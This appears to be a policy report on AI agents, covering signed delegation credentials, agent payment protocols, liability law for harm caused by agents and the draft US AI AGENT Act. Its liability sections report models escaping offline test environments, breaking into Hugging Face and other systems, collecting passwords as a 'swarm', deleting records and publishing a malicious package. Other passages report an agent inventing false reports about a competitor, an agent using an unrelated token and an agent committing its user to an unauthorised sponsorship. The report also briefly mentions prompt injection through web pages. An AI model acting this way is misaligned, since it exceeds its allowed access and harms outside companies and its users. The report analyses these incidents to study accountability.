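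The delegation token holds the grant of authority. It includes a *hash* of each of the other two tokens, a short code calculated from that token's contents. If someone swaps in a different agent's token, the hash no longer matches. The user's digital signature covers the whole grant, so changing a $500 limit to $5,000 makes the signature invalid.

Users will want to state the limits in ordinary language, but South and colleagues consider it too imprecise to enforce on its own. Two programs may classify different emails as "private", and a hidden instruction on a web page may cause a model to ignore what its user wrote. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user reads and approves. Ordinary software enforces the rules, so they still apply if someone tricks the agent. This works best for access to things that a program can list, such as folders,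 websites and accounts. An open-ended task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to turn into rules.

The grant can also show the other side what an agent cannot do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a medical website with the doctor's ordinary password. The website treats the agent as able to use the whole patient record, including a video, but the agent can only read text. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard note that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credentials had stated that it could only read text, the website could have prompted a person to watch the video.

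### Buying a camera with a subagent

Suppose Nora wants an AI agent to buy her a camera for no more than $500, and the agent uses a subagent to place the order. With signed grants, the purchase could go like this:

1. Nora logs in to her identity service and registers the agent, which gives the two of them their ID tokens.
2. She types what she wants. Software turns it into rules that allow one camera, a total price of up to $500 including delivery, three named shops, one subagent and a deadline of midnight on Friday. She reads the rules and signs the delegation token.
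3. The agent finds a suitable camera for $430. It starts a subagent to place the order and signs a second, narrower grant, which allows up to $450 at that one shop until the end of the day.
4. The shop's software checks both signatures, and checks that the second grant allows nothing that the first did not. It then compares the order with the limits and asks Nora's identity service whether she has cancelled anything.
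5. The shop accepts the order and stores the grants with it. If a dispute arises, its records lead from the subagent to the agent and from the agent to Nora.

If the subagent had tried to buy a $900 camera, the shop would have refused. A shop that could have checked the limit almost instantly but didn't has a much weaker claim to payment than one that could not see it.

If Nora cancels the grant on Wednesday, her signature on the token remains mathematically valid, so a shop that checks only the signature will go on accepting orders until Friday. Similarly, a buyer who had not heard of an auctioneer's dismissal could still rely on the auctioneer's authority. The shop must also check whether Nora has cancelled the grant, and her cancellation has to apply to the subagent's grant as well as the agent's. Short deadlines limit the damage when a shop skips that check.

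Spending limits cause another problem when an agent has several subagents. Suppose Nora had allowed five, and the agent gave each of them a grant for $500 at a different shop. Every shop would see a valid order within the limit, but together they could charge her

5 × $500 = $2,500

No shop can discover this alone, so something has to keep a running total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that sets aside the amount of each transaction from both the single-purchase limit and the overall limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. The first $430 order would leave $70 of Nora's $500, and the other four subagents would get nothing. But every purchase then depends on a central record being available and correct.

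### Payment schemes in use

*Provable Authority* describes three narrower versions of this idea that payment companies and AI developers have built. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's permission in signed "mandates". A hash ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction, so nobody can reuse a mandate for a $430 camera to buy a $430 watch. The protocol also returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies the agent to the merchant. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout.

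A shop could therefore sensibly want both AP2 and Visa's protocol. Visa's scheme helps the shop tell a recognised shopping agent from an unknown bot before any purchase is made. If Nora later disputes the charge, the AP2 mandate is evidence that she agreed to the purchase.

AP2's design needed strengthening against "replay", in which somebody presents a genuine mandate a second time. According to *Provable Authority*, Lan and colleagues addressed this by adding a rule that each mandate can be used only once.

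These schemes cover purchases, where tracing was already easiest because a buyer has to give the shop payment details. The agent that attacked Shambaugh and the one that sent the false tip to the police were not buying anything, and a bot that reserves restaurant tables may not pay anything either. Identifying those agents would require blogs, public forms and booking sites to ask for credentials, and they have less reason to do so than a shop that worries about disputed charges.

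### Privacy and gatekeeping

Traceability can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. An employee who uses an AI agent to send documents to a journalist has good reason not to attach a signed token. A central identity service could also record every shop, clinic and newspaper that a person's agent visits.

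Better design can reduce this loss of privacy. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only what a particular transaction requires. The camera shop needs to know that somebody has authorised $450 and that it can reach a responsible person if something goes wrong, but it doesn't need Nora's name or her other purchases. But this protection depends on the intermediary that knows her name, which might suffer a data breach or give in too easily to demands for information. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. It seems easier to justify for payments and access to medical records than for reading websites or posting opinions.

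Identifiers also make agents easier to exclude. Amazon complained that Perplexity's shopping assistant entered its store covertly. If every assistant had to identify itself, Amazon could block its competitors' assistants and admit its own. Chan and colleagues expect the adoption of identity systems to depend heavily on large platforms, which would give those companies a lot of influence over which credentials count. A small developer might then need a platform's approval before its agent could do anything useful.

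This could defeat the purpose of the system, since developers have a reason to disguise their agents if agents that identify themselves get blocked. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging identification by offering agents a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits. They add that there may not be much time to introduce such channels, because agents will need them less once they can use ordinary websites well. A platform that profits from showing advertisements to human visitors may not want to offer one.

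### Private machines and stolen credentials

Shambaugh points out that safeguards at the big AI companies don't cover open models running on people's own computers. Signed grants have an advantage over log searches here because the shop asks for the credential wherever the model runs, and an agent on Nora's laptop can present the same tokens as one in a data centre.

But an operator who doesn't want to be found can have the agent pose as a person. Websites then have to detect the agent themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs tend to be unreliable. Websites could be certain of catching agents without credentials only by requiring credentials from everyone, including people, which would do much more harm to privacy. Identification therefore works better against careless operators, who probably cause many accidents, than against those who plan to do harm.

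Criminals can also steal credentials. A stolen token is in one way worse than no token, because it leads investigators to an innocent person. An agent can use the wrong token without anyone stealing it, as PocketOS's agent did when it used a valid token it found in an unrelated file. Limiting each grant to one agent and one task guards against this, but not against the misuse of a token that was meant for the job.

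### What a valid signature does not show

Even a perfect credential shows only what the user permitted. Suppose Nora owns several lenses and assumes that any sensible buyer would choose a camera that fits them. The AI agent buys a $430 camera that doesn't fit. Every signature is valid, the price is within the limit and the shop has done nothing wrong. A human agent who knew about the lenses would have breached a duty by ignoring them, but the rules Nora signed don't mention lenses.

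She approved those rules, but because of approval fatigue, her signature may be weak evidence that she understood what the software had left out. A court should be able to look at her original message and the agent's log as well as the signed grant.

Shambaugh's case has the same gap. With an identifier on the agent's account, he could have found its operator on the first day and asked them to take the post down. But he still would not have known whether the operator had ordered the attack, approved it or not been paying attention. To find out, he would have needed the operator's messages and the history of the configuration file, and only the operator had both.

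## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while taking a very hard cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. They were supposed to work without internet access, but they found a way online and searched other companies' computers for the answers. OpenAI calls the case evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at an unnamed service.

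The four break-ins by Anthropic's models also happened during security tests, which an outside partner had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because the names were similar, then downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the cases then known as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. The change matters legally because recklessness by the models suggests that responsibility lies with the developer that trained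 them, and not only with the partner that built the misconfigured tests.

If a person had done these things, the victims could have sued that person. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) found in August that nobody was sure who was liable when an AI agent did them. Developers, deployers and users each contribute to the harm, so each can blame the others. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem, a term that Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. They can also all blame the software, which cannot pay damages.

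### The FTC and "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, criticized that last excuse at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to companies describing their AI agents as if they were people. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considers this the Trump administration's clearest message so far on liability for autonomous agents.

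According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trail later showed it doing what it had been told. This is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI told its models to solve a test and one of them wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about audit trails. OpenAI chose the test, relaxed the safeguards and ran the computers the models escaped from, so it could be responsible for the break-in even though nobody ordered it.

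As Brinsa points out, no rule, statute or court decision yet backs Ferguson's position. The FTC had also been moving the other way. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it still pursues false claims about AI products but has cut back on cases about what the products can do. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He did not think a provider was liable merely because customers could misuse its product. His two positions are compatible, since nobody misused OpenAI's models, but they suggest he would pursue a company more readily for its own conduct than for its customers' conduct.

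The FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. It plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The investigation could change how the companies run their tests, but it would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

The obvious claim would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of hacking sue. But the Act covers people who "intentionally" gain access. OpenAI meant to run a test, and there is no sign that anyone there meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The appeal judges in the Perplexity case treated an AI assistant as its user's tool. By that reasoning, OpenAI might be the one that gained access, but this would not show that it intended to. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee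 that hacking laws are poorly equipped for AI agents.

A victim would therefore probably turn to tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract and often requires no intention at all. It offers four main routes:

| Route | What the victim must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An agent committed a wrong within its authority or job | Software cannot commit a legal wrong, or it strayed too far from its task |
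| Negligence | The defendant was careless, and this caused the harm | The harm was unforeseeable, or the defendant took reasonable care |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Nobody can identify the defect, or nobody supplied the product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Courts apply the rule to very few activities |

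### Vicarious liability

Under § 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrong if the act was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer had forbidden the conduct and supervised carefully. A delivery company must pay if its driver speeds and hits a cyclist on the delivery round, but usually not if the driver has abandoned the round to visit a friend in another town and hits a cyclist there. Lawyers call this kind of departure from work a "frolic".

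The victim must first show that somebody committed a wrong. Software can't legally commit one, so a court would have to judge its conduct as if a person had done it. Anat Lior, whom Kolt cites, has explored this kind of analogy with employment.

If a court accepted the analogy, the software's autonomy would not always help the defendant. Anthropic reports that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". It offers this as evidence that the misconduct was narrow, but it would also help a victim, because an employee who breaks the rules to get a job done is usually still doing the job. Some of OpenAI's agents were closer to a frolic, because they had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and passwords for a group of agents that called itself a "swarm".

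The control test is a bigger difficulty. An employer has the right to control how an employee works, whereas a client who hires an independent contractor mostly just specifies the result and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. If courts applied this test to AI agents, a firm could reduce its liability by giving its agent more freedom. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

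Suppose a firm's AI agent causes outsiders an expected $100,000 of harm a year. Proper oversight would cost the firm $20,000 and reduce the harm to $40,000, so everyone together would be $40,000 better off. Whether the firm pays for it depends on the rule:

| Rule | Firm's cost with oversight | Firm's cost without oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it controls the agent | $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000 | $0 |
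| Liable either way | $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000 | $100,000 |

Under the control test, the firm saves $60,000 by looking away.

The real test is slightly better than this, because it depends on whether the employer had the *right* to control the work, even if it never used that right. A firm that could read its agent's messages but never did would still count as being in control. But it could avoid this by choosing an agent it can't supervise, or by leaving all the controls with a vendor. The rule harms victims less when the contractor is human, because they can sue the contractor instead.

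### Negligence

Section 7.05 of the Restatement avoids this problem by making a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Failing to control the agent is then a reason for liability. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) divides the duty similarly. A person who picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection, but if that agent then picks other agents, the person's fault is more likely to be poor supervision.

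Negligence is limited to foreseeable harm. The defence that unpredictable software made the harm unforeseeable looks weak in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI staff had seen earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal system, and OpenAI's security team repaired it and let testing resume. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days.

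OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant the earlier messages were. This would be a poor excuse in court, because the law would normally treat the employees' knowledge as the company's. Hugging Face would still have to prove that a reasonable company would have stopped the tests, and that stopping them would have prevented the break-in.

Anthropic had also described milder forms of its models' misconduct in earlier publications. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so it is fairly clear that reasonable care required isolating them. Who was careless is less clear, because the partner built the misconfigured tests, but Anthropic chose the partner and was running powerful models without their usual safeguards.

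Few shop owners without such warnings would foresee that an AI agent would invent reports of children injured by a competitor's toys, but many could foresee that an agent told only to make money might mislead people. The result therefore depends on how generally the court describes the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how to divide the blame between the owner and the developer.

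Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate harm to third parties. Under negligence, the victim bears the loss when harm occurs even though everyone was careful. People accept this for ordinary activities such as cycling, where everyone both takes and imposes risks. It is less fair when a company earns money from an AI agent and the victim never dealt with the company.

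Courts would also need to decide how much care to expect from AI agents. The Restatement holds human agents with special skills to a higher standard. Kolt worries that a similar rule for software would discourage rich developers from building specialised agents, such as those for tax returns, and leave the field to smaller companies with less reliable products. A court could avoid this by setting the standard according to the task, so that a general-purpose agent filling in a tax return must meet the same standard as a specialised one.

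### Defective products and dangerous activities

In a product liability claim, the victim may not have to prove that anyone was careless. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, and the victim can sue any company in the supply chain. But Gabison and Xian note that courts often decide design cases by asking whether a better design was available, which is close to asking whether the developer was careful.

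The software's autonomy matters less here, because a developer can hardly defend a product by arguing that it behaves in ways nobody wants. But the victim has to identify what was wrong with the product, which even developers can find difficult. Anthropic studied its own training data and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning of the model that published the malicious package. An outsider without that data would have much less chance. The victim may find it easier to point to a missing safeguard. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in detail. This kind of evidence shows that a safer design was possible.

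Product liability also has problems unrelated to autonomy. Software resembles both a product and a service, and American courts have not settled which it is. Product liability rarely covers purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose agent overpaid for a hotel. Most of the Hugging Face break-in was carried out by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it is doubtful that such a model counts as a product.

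Strict liability for dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage however careful it was. Courts reserve the rule for activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Using an AI agent to answer email meets neither condition. A company that tests how well powerful models can hack, with their safeguards off, would have a much harder time arguing that its activity is common. But if isolating the test would have removed nearly all the danger, a court might still treat the case as negligence.

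### Who can prevent harm, and who can pay?

Kolt prefers to assign liability based on who can prevent harm and who has the resources to repair it. If liability depended mainly on blame, everyone involved could point to the agent's autonomy as an excuse. Evidence that someone can prevent harm includes access to safety tests and the power to change how the agent is designed or operated.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 million, which gives an expected loss of $10,000. Each party can take one precaution:

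| Party | Precaution's effect on the risk | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cuts it by 50% | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Deployer | Cuts it by 60% | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| User | Cuts it by 10% | $3,000 | $1,000 | −$2,000 |

The deployer can prevent the most harm, but the developer can prevent the most harm per dollar. Once the developer has acted, the expected loss is $5,000. Only the developer should act, because the deployer would have to spend $4,000 to reduce that loss by another $3,000.

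The threat of liability will persuade the developer only if it has something to lose. If its assets are $50,000, that is the most it can pay, and its own expected loss is

1% × $50,000 = $500

Halving the risk would save it $250 and cost $2,000, so it has no financial reason to do so. It would need assets of at least $400,000 for the precaution to be worth the cost. If the harm occurred, the victim would be left with at least $950,000 in uncompensated losses.

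Kolt's criteria then point to different parties. The developer is best placed to prevent the harm, but a large deployer may be the only one able to pay for it, and Kolt does not explain how to choose between them. One answer is to hold the deployer liable and let it bargain. The deployer would do better to pay the developer $2,000 to take the cheaper precaution than to spend $4,000 on its own. Gabison and Xian similarly expect contracts to divide the risk once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. This works if the deployer can check that the developer did what it was paid for and if the developer is willing to negotiate, but a small travel agency is unlikely to get special terms from a company the size of OpenAI.

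A court could also let the victim collect the whole amount from either the developer or the deployer and leave the two companies to settle their shares. The victim would not have to work out which company was at fault, but a careful deployer may have to pay a good deal if the developer has no money.

Users should seldom bear the loss in a case like this, because they can do little to prevent it. The figures would be different if the user had given the agent an administrator's password it did not need.

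### Can insurance fill the gap?

Insurance helps when a responsible company is too poor to pay. Suppose the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 million. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $10,000 without the precaution and $5,000 with it. The developer would gain $3,000 by taking the precaution, just as if it had enough assets of its own. The insurance would also compensate victims.

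The insurance would probably have to be compulsory. An uninsured developer faces an expected loss of only $500, so it would not choose to pay thousands for a policy that mostly protects other people. Legislators long ago made insurance compulsory for drivers to solve the same problem. The insurer also has to see whether the developer took the precaution. If every developer pays the same premium, none gains by being careful, and insurance makes the moral hazard worse. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that keep proper records and ask before taking risky steps.

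Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI-related harm. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, which in March 2026 announced liability insurance for small businesses that use AI. Ordinary policies may also cover some of this harm, but businesses cannot count on it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has published optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers have been able to use these clauses since January 2026. A business whose policy includes one may have no cover for harm caused by its AI agent unless it buys separate insurance.

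Insurers can cover a million drivers because the drivers don't all crash on the same day. They have reason to be more cautious about AI agents, because one update to a model might cause the same fault at a million businesses that use it, and the insurer would then have to pay every claim at once.

### How much does the law need to change?

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They argue that the law should therefore judge these systems by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. In their view, the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software are responsible. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they write that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

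An objective standard works well for the invented reports about toys, because the competitor would not have to show that the software meant to lie or that the shop owner knew about the reports. The competitor could instead ask whether the owner and the developer had taken the care that the law expects of someone who uses a human marketer. But the standard does not determine how much each of them should pay, and it offers little help with crimes such as hacking, where legislators had good reason to make intention part of the offence.

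Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that whoever deploys an AI agent should be responsible for it, as an employer is for an employee. Otherwise, he argues, companies would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software just to avoid liability. A German court took a similar position in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the argument that users can check the answers. Schneier's rule works well when the deployer is a company, but it is harsh on a person who uses an assistant to book a holiday and has no say in how the assistant works.

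Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks existing law needs only modest changes. According to The Regulatory Review, he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and finds distinctive liability problems only in complex systems and in those that benefit third parties. He would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. For problems of causation, he would borrow solutions from medical malpractice law, where patients also struggle to prove what went wrong.

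Herbosch is right that courts have dealt with obscure causes before. But the proposal about training data has a practical weakness, because Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody may be able to trace a particular act to particular data. Courts would help victims more if they also presumed a defect when the developer could not explain what had happened.

Yao's proposal is more elaborate. It asks courts to examine the log of what the person and the agent did, find the step that caused the harm, and sort it by the relationship between them at that moment:

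| What was happening | Example | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The person controlled each step | A calculator gives a wrong total | The ordinary rules on defective products apply |
| The person set the goal and the agent chose the means | An agent buys something extravagant | The developer or deployer, if it allowed risky steps without confirmation |
| The agent advised and the person acted | A lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases | The lawyer, unless the software hid its uncertainty |
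| The agent drifted to a goal nobody had set | A companion chatbot starts encouraging self-harm | The developer, under strict product liability |

In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao does not count this as drift because the sponsorship was a means to his goal. But a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and the companies behind the agent may be liable if it had no spending limit and could agree to one without asking him to confirm. If Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

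Yao would judge developers by a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Under this standard, an agent should get confirmation before high-risk steps, show how sure it is of its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court can check for these features more easily than it can judge whether a model's output was reasonable. If the company that controlled the records failed to keep them, the court could assume that they would have supported the case against it.

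The test is useful because it classifies individual steps rather than whole incidents. But it depends on what the user approved, and Yao acknowledges that approval fatigue could weaken it and that nobody has yet tried the framework on real court decisions. The test also does more to divide blame between users and developers than to help outsiders, and there was little blame to divide in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was both developer and user.

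### Laws that already apply

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law does not affect other defences, so a company can still try to show that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. A victim who relies on negligence still has to prove it.

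The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, confirms that software, including AI systems, is a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove damage, a defect and a link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer also stays responsible for changes under its control, such as updates.

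The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. A developer whose agent did something entirely new would presumably try to use this defence.

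Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. A family whose AI agent deletes its photographs could have a claim. PocketOS could not claim for its lost database, and Hugging Face could not claim either, because both are businesses. The directive also does not cover damage to someone's reputation or an unwanted purchase. Victims it does not cover have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

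Agency law has already helped a claimant pursue a case against the company that supplied the software, in the American case *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. All of them rejected him, once in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it was not the employer and only supplied the software.

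Federal discrimination law defines an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could plausibly be an agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

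The alleged legal agent here is a company, so Lin did not have to decide whether a program can be one. She did not have to rule on intent either, because Mobley's surviving claim concerned only the screening's effect on protected groups. The ruling depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not directly help the victim of a break-in. But an employer that hands part of its hiring to a vendor's software may have made the vendor its agent, and the vendor can then be liable alongside the employer.

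## What do governments require of AI agents?

Most of the binding law that applies to AI agents does not mention them. Legislators wrote it about AI systems, consumers or personal data in general, and it applies to an agent only when the agent does something it already covers. Official texts that name agents are mostly bills, drafts and voluntary guidance. A company can ignore guidance without breaking the law, although a court may consult it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

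| Measure | Kind | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Binding law | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| UK consumer and data protection law | Binding law, with official guidance on agents | Guidance from March 2026 |
| US AI AGENT Act | Bill | Introduced on 21 July 2026 and sent to a Senate committee |
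| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance | Published on 22 January 2026 |
| US work on agent identity standards | Drafts and voluntary guidelines | Concept paper from 5 February 2026 |

### Which agents would the AI AGENT Act cover?

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June and introduced the bill, S. 5051, three weeks later. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft, though some of the wording may have changed.

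The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, which would include Amazon.

The draft's definition of a custodial user agent requires transparency, so software that enters a platform covertly does not qualify. Such software gets no right of access, but the draft's duties of loyalty and care, read literally, do not apply to it either. The draft also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so someone running OpenClaw on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's official interface.

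Warner cited the Hugging Face break-in when introducing the bill, but these duties would not have covered OpenAI's agents because they were not acting for a consumer. A more relevant companion bill would require the National Security Agency to lead testing of the most advanced models before release, according to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Warner's office.

### What the bill would require of agents

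Users could appoint one or more agents to shop, manage content and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The FTC would have 180 days to write rules that let platforms verify an agent's authority and learn promptly when a user cancels it. A shop would then have less excuse for continuing to accept orders from Nora's agent after she had cancelled its authority.

The draft bill does not settle when an agent's act binds its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. If a registered agent with a $500 limit buys a $900 camera, it has ignored its user's directions and the FTC could take action, but existing contract and agency law still determines who pays for the camera. The bill assigns part of the problem to a working group, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake" by agents. The description of the group's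 task does not mention harm to consumers.

Under the loyalty rule, an agent may not act in a way that benefits itself at the user's expense, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Read literally, the first prohibition does not cover a hidden commission, because the draft defines the agent as the software, and the commission benefits the provider, defined as the company behind it. A court would probably read the rule to include the company, and the other two prohibitions would cover most cases anyway. For example, someone who asks for the best price reasonably expects not to pay $450 when the agent has found the same item for $425.

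Unlike the duty of loyalty in agency law, these duties cannot be waived, even with the user's informed consent. This prevents companies from avoiding them through terms of service that users haven't read, but it also prevents users from knowingly choosing a free agent that sometimes favours sponsors. Davis Wright Tremaine expect providers to move towards subscriptions and flat fees, especially since the draft also bans using customers' data for advertising.

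The draft is stricter than the Restatement about subagents. Agency law lets a legal agent infer the principal's consent and makes an exception for emergencies. Under the draft, an agent may pass its authority to another company's AI system only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and the new agent must owe the same duties. The draft has no exception for emergencies such as a burst pipe. It also doesn't make clear whether an agent needs permission to start a subagent that the same company runs. If it does, the umbrella shop's owner might have to approve each of the three helpers.

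Agents must also keep real-time records of their actions and show them to the user on request. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School objects that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted. This is a fair objection to using the records as proof of loyalty, but the draft requires only a record of actions. A bigger weakness is that only the user has a right to see the record, and the user can tell the agent to delete it. A restaurant left with six empty tables would have no right to see it.

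Goodman also doubts that an agent can always tell what its user wants. Shoppers weigh price against quality, ethics and taste, often inconsistently. If an agent buys the more expensive phonograph, an investigator may be unable to tell whether it misjudged the user's taste or favoured a seller.

### A separate entrance to the platforms

Large platforms would have to provide an interface for authorised agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to their costs and risks. Goodman compares this requirement to the American rules that let people connect their own telephones to the network and keep their numbers when they switched companies. If customers chose Amazon's own assistant, Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure that it served their interests rather than Amazon's.

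The bill would not clearly settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Comet works through the customer's own browser, whereas the bill would have agents use a separate interface with its own security rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a browser and appear to the platform as the user. Amazon might have to admit a registered Perplexity agent through the separate interface but could still argue that its terms ban Comet from using the site through a customer's browser.

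Platforms have reasonable grounds to object. Every new access point gives attackers another target, and a duty to offer "functionally equivalent" access could lead to disputes over whether a competitor's connection is as good as the platform's own. A platform may refuse an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud, but one fraud would not be enough under that clause. It could still refuse the agent under its own security standards if it reported the refusal to the FTC and gave its reasons. The draft suggests giving the provider 14 days to fix the problem, during which the platform could keep the agent out.

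Europe's experience suggests that duties to work with competing services are hard to enforce. Goodman points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes this duty on the largest platforms, and that regulators have struggled to apply the act to Meta and Apple.

### Who would enforce it?

The FTC would treat a breach like a violation of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and each affected user would count as a separate violation. This addresses the problem that nobody sues over $25. Suppose an agent steered 200,000 users to a seller that charged them $25 too much. The loss is $5 million, but at $50,000 per violation, roughly the current maximum, the theoretical penalty is

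200,000 × $50,000 = $10 billion

A court would be unlikely to award that much, but even a small fraction would exceed the company's gain. To get a civil penalty, though, the FTC normally has to prove that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct broke the rule. That could be difficult when nobody ordered the favouritism, as was apparently the case with Claude Code.

Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue. It also treats an agent's violations as the provider's only when they form "a pattern or practice". However, another clause lets the FTC remove a provider from the register if any of its agents has broken a duty. An individual with one large loss would still have to rely on contract or tort law.

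Much would therefore depend on the FTC. Goodman worries about its independence because, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. If the FTC decided which AI agents may use the largest platforms, it could favour a president's friends or punish companies he disliked.

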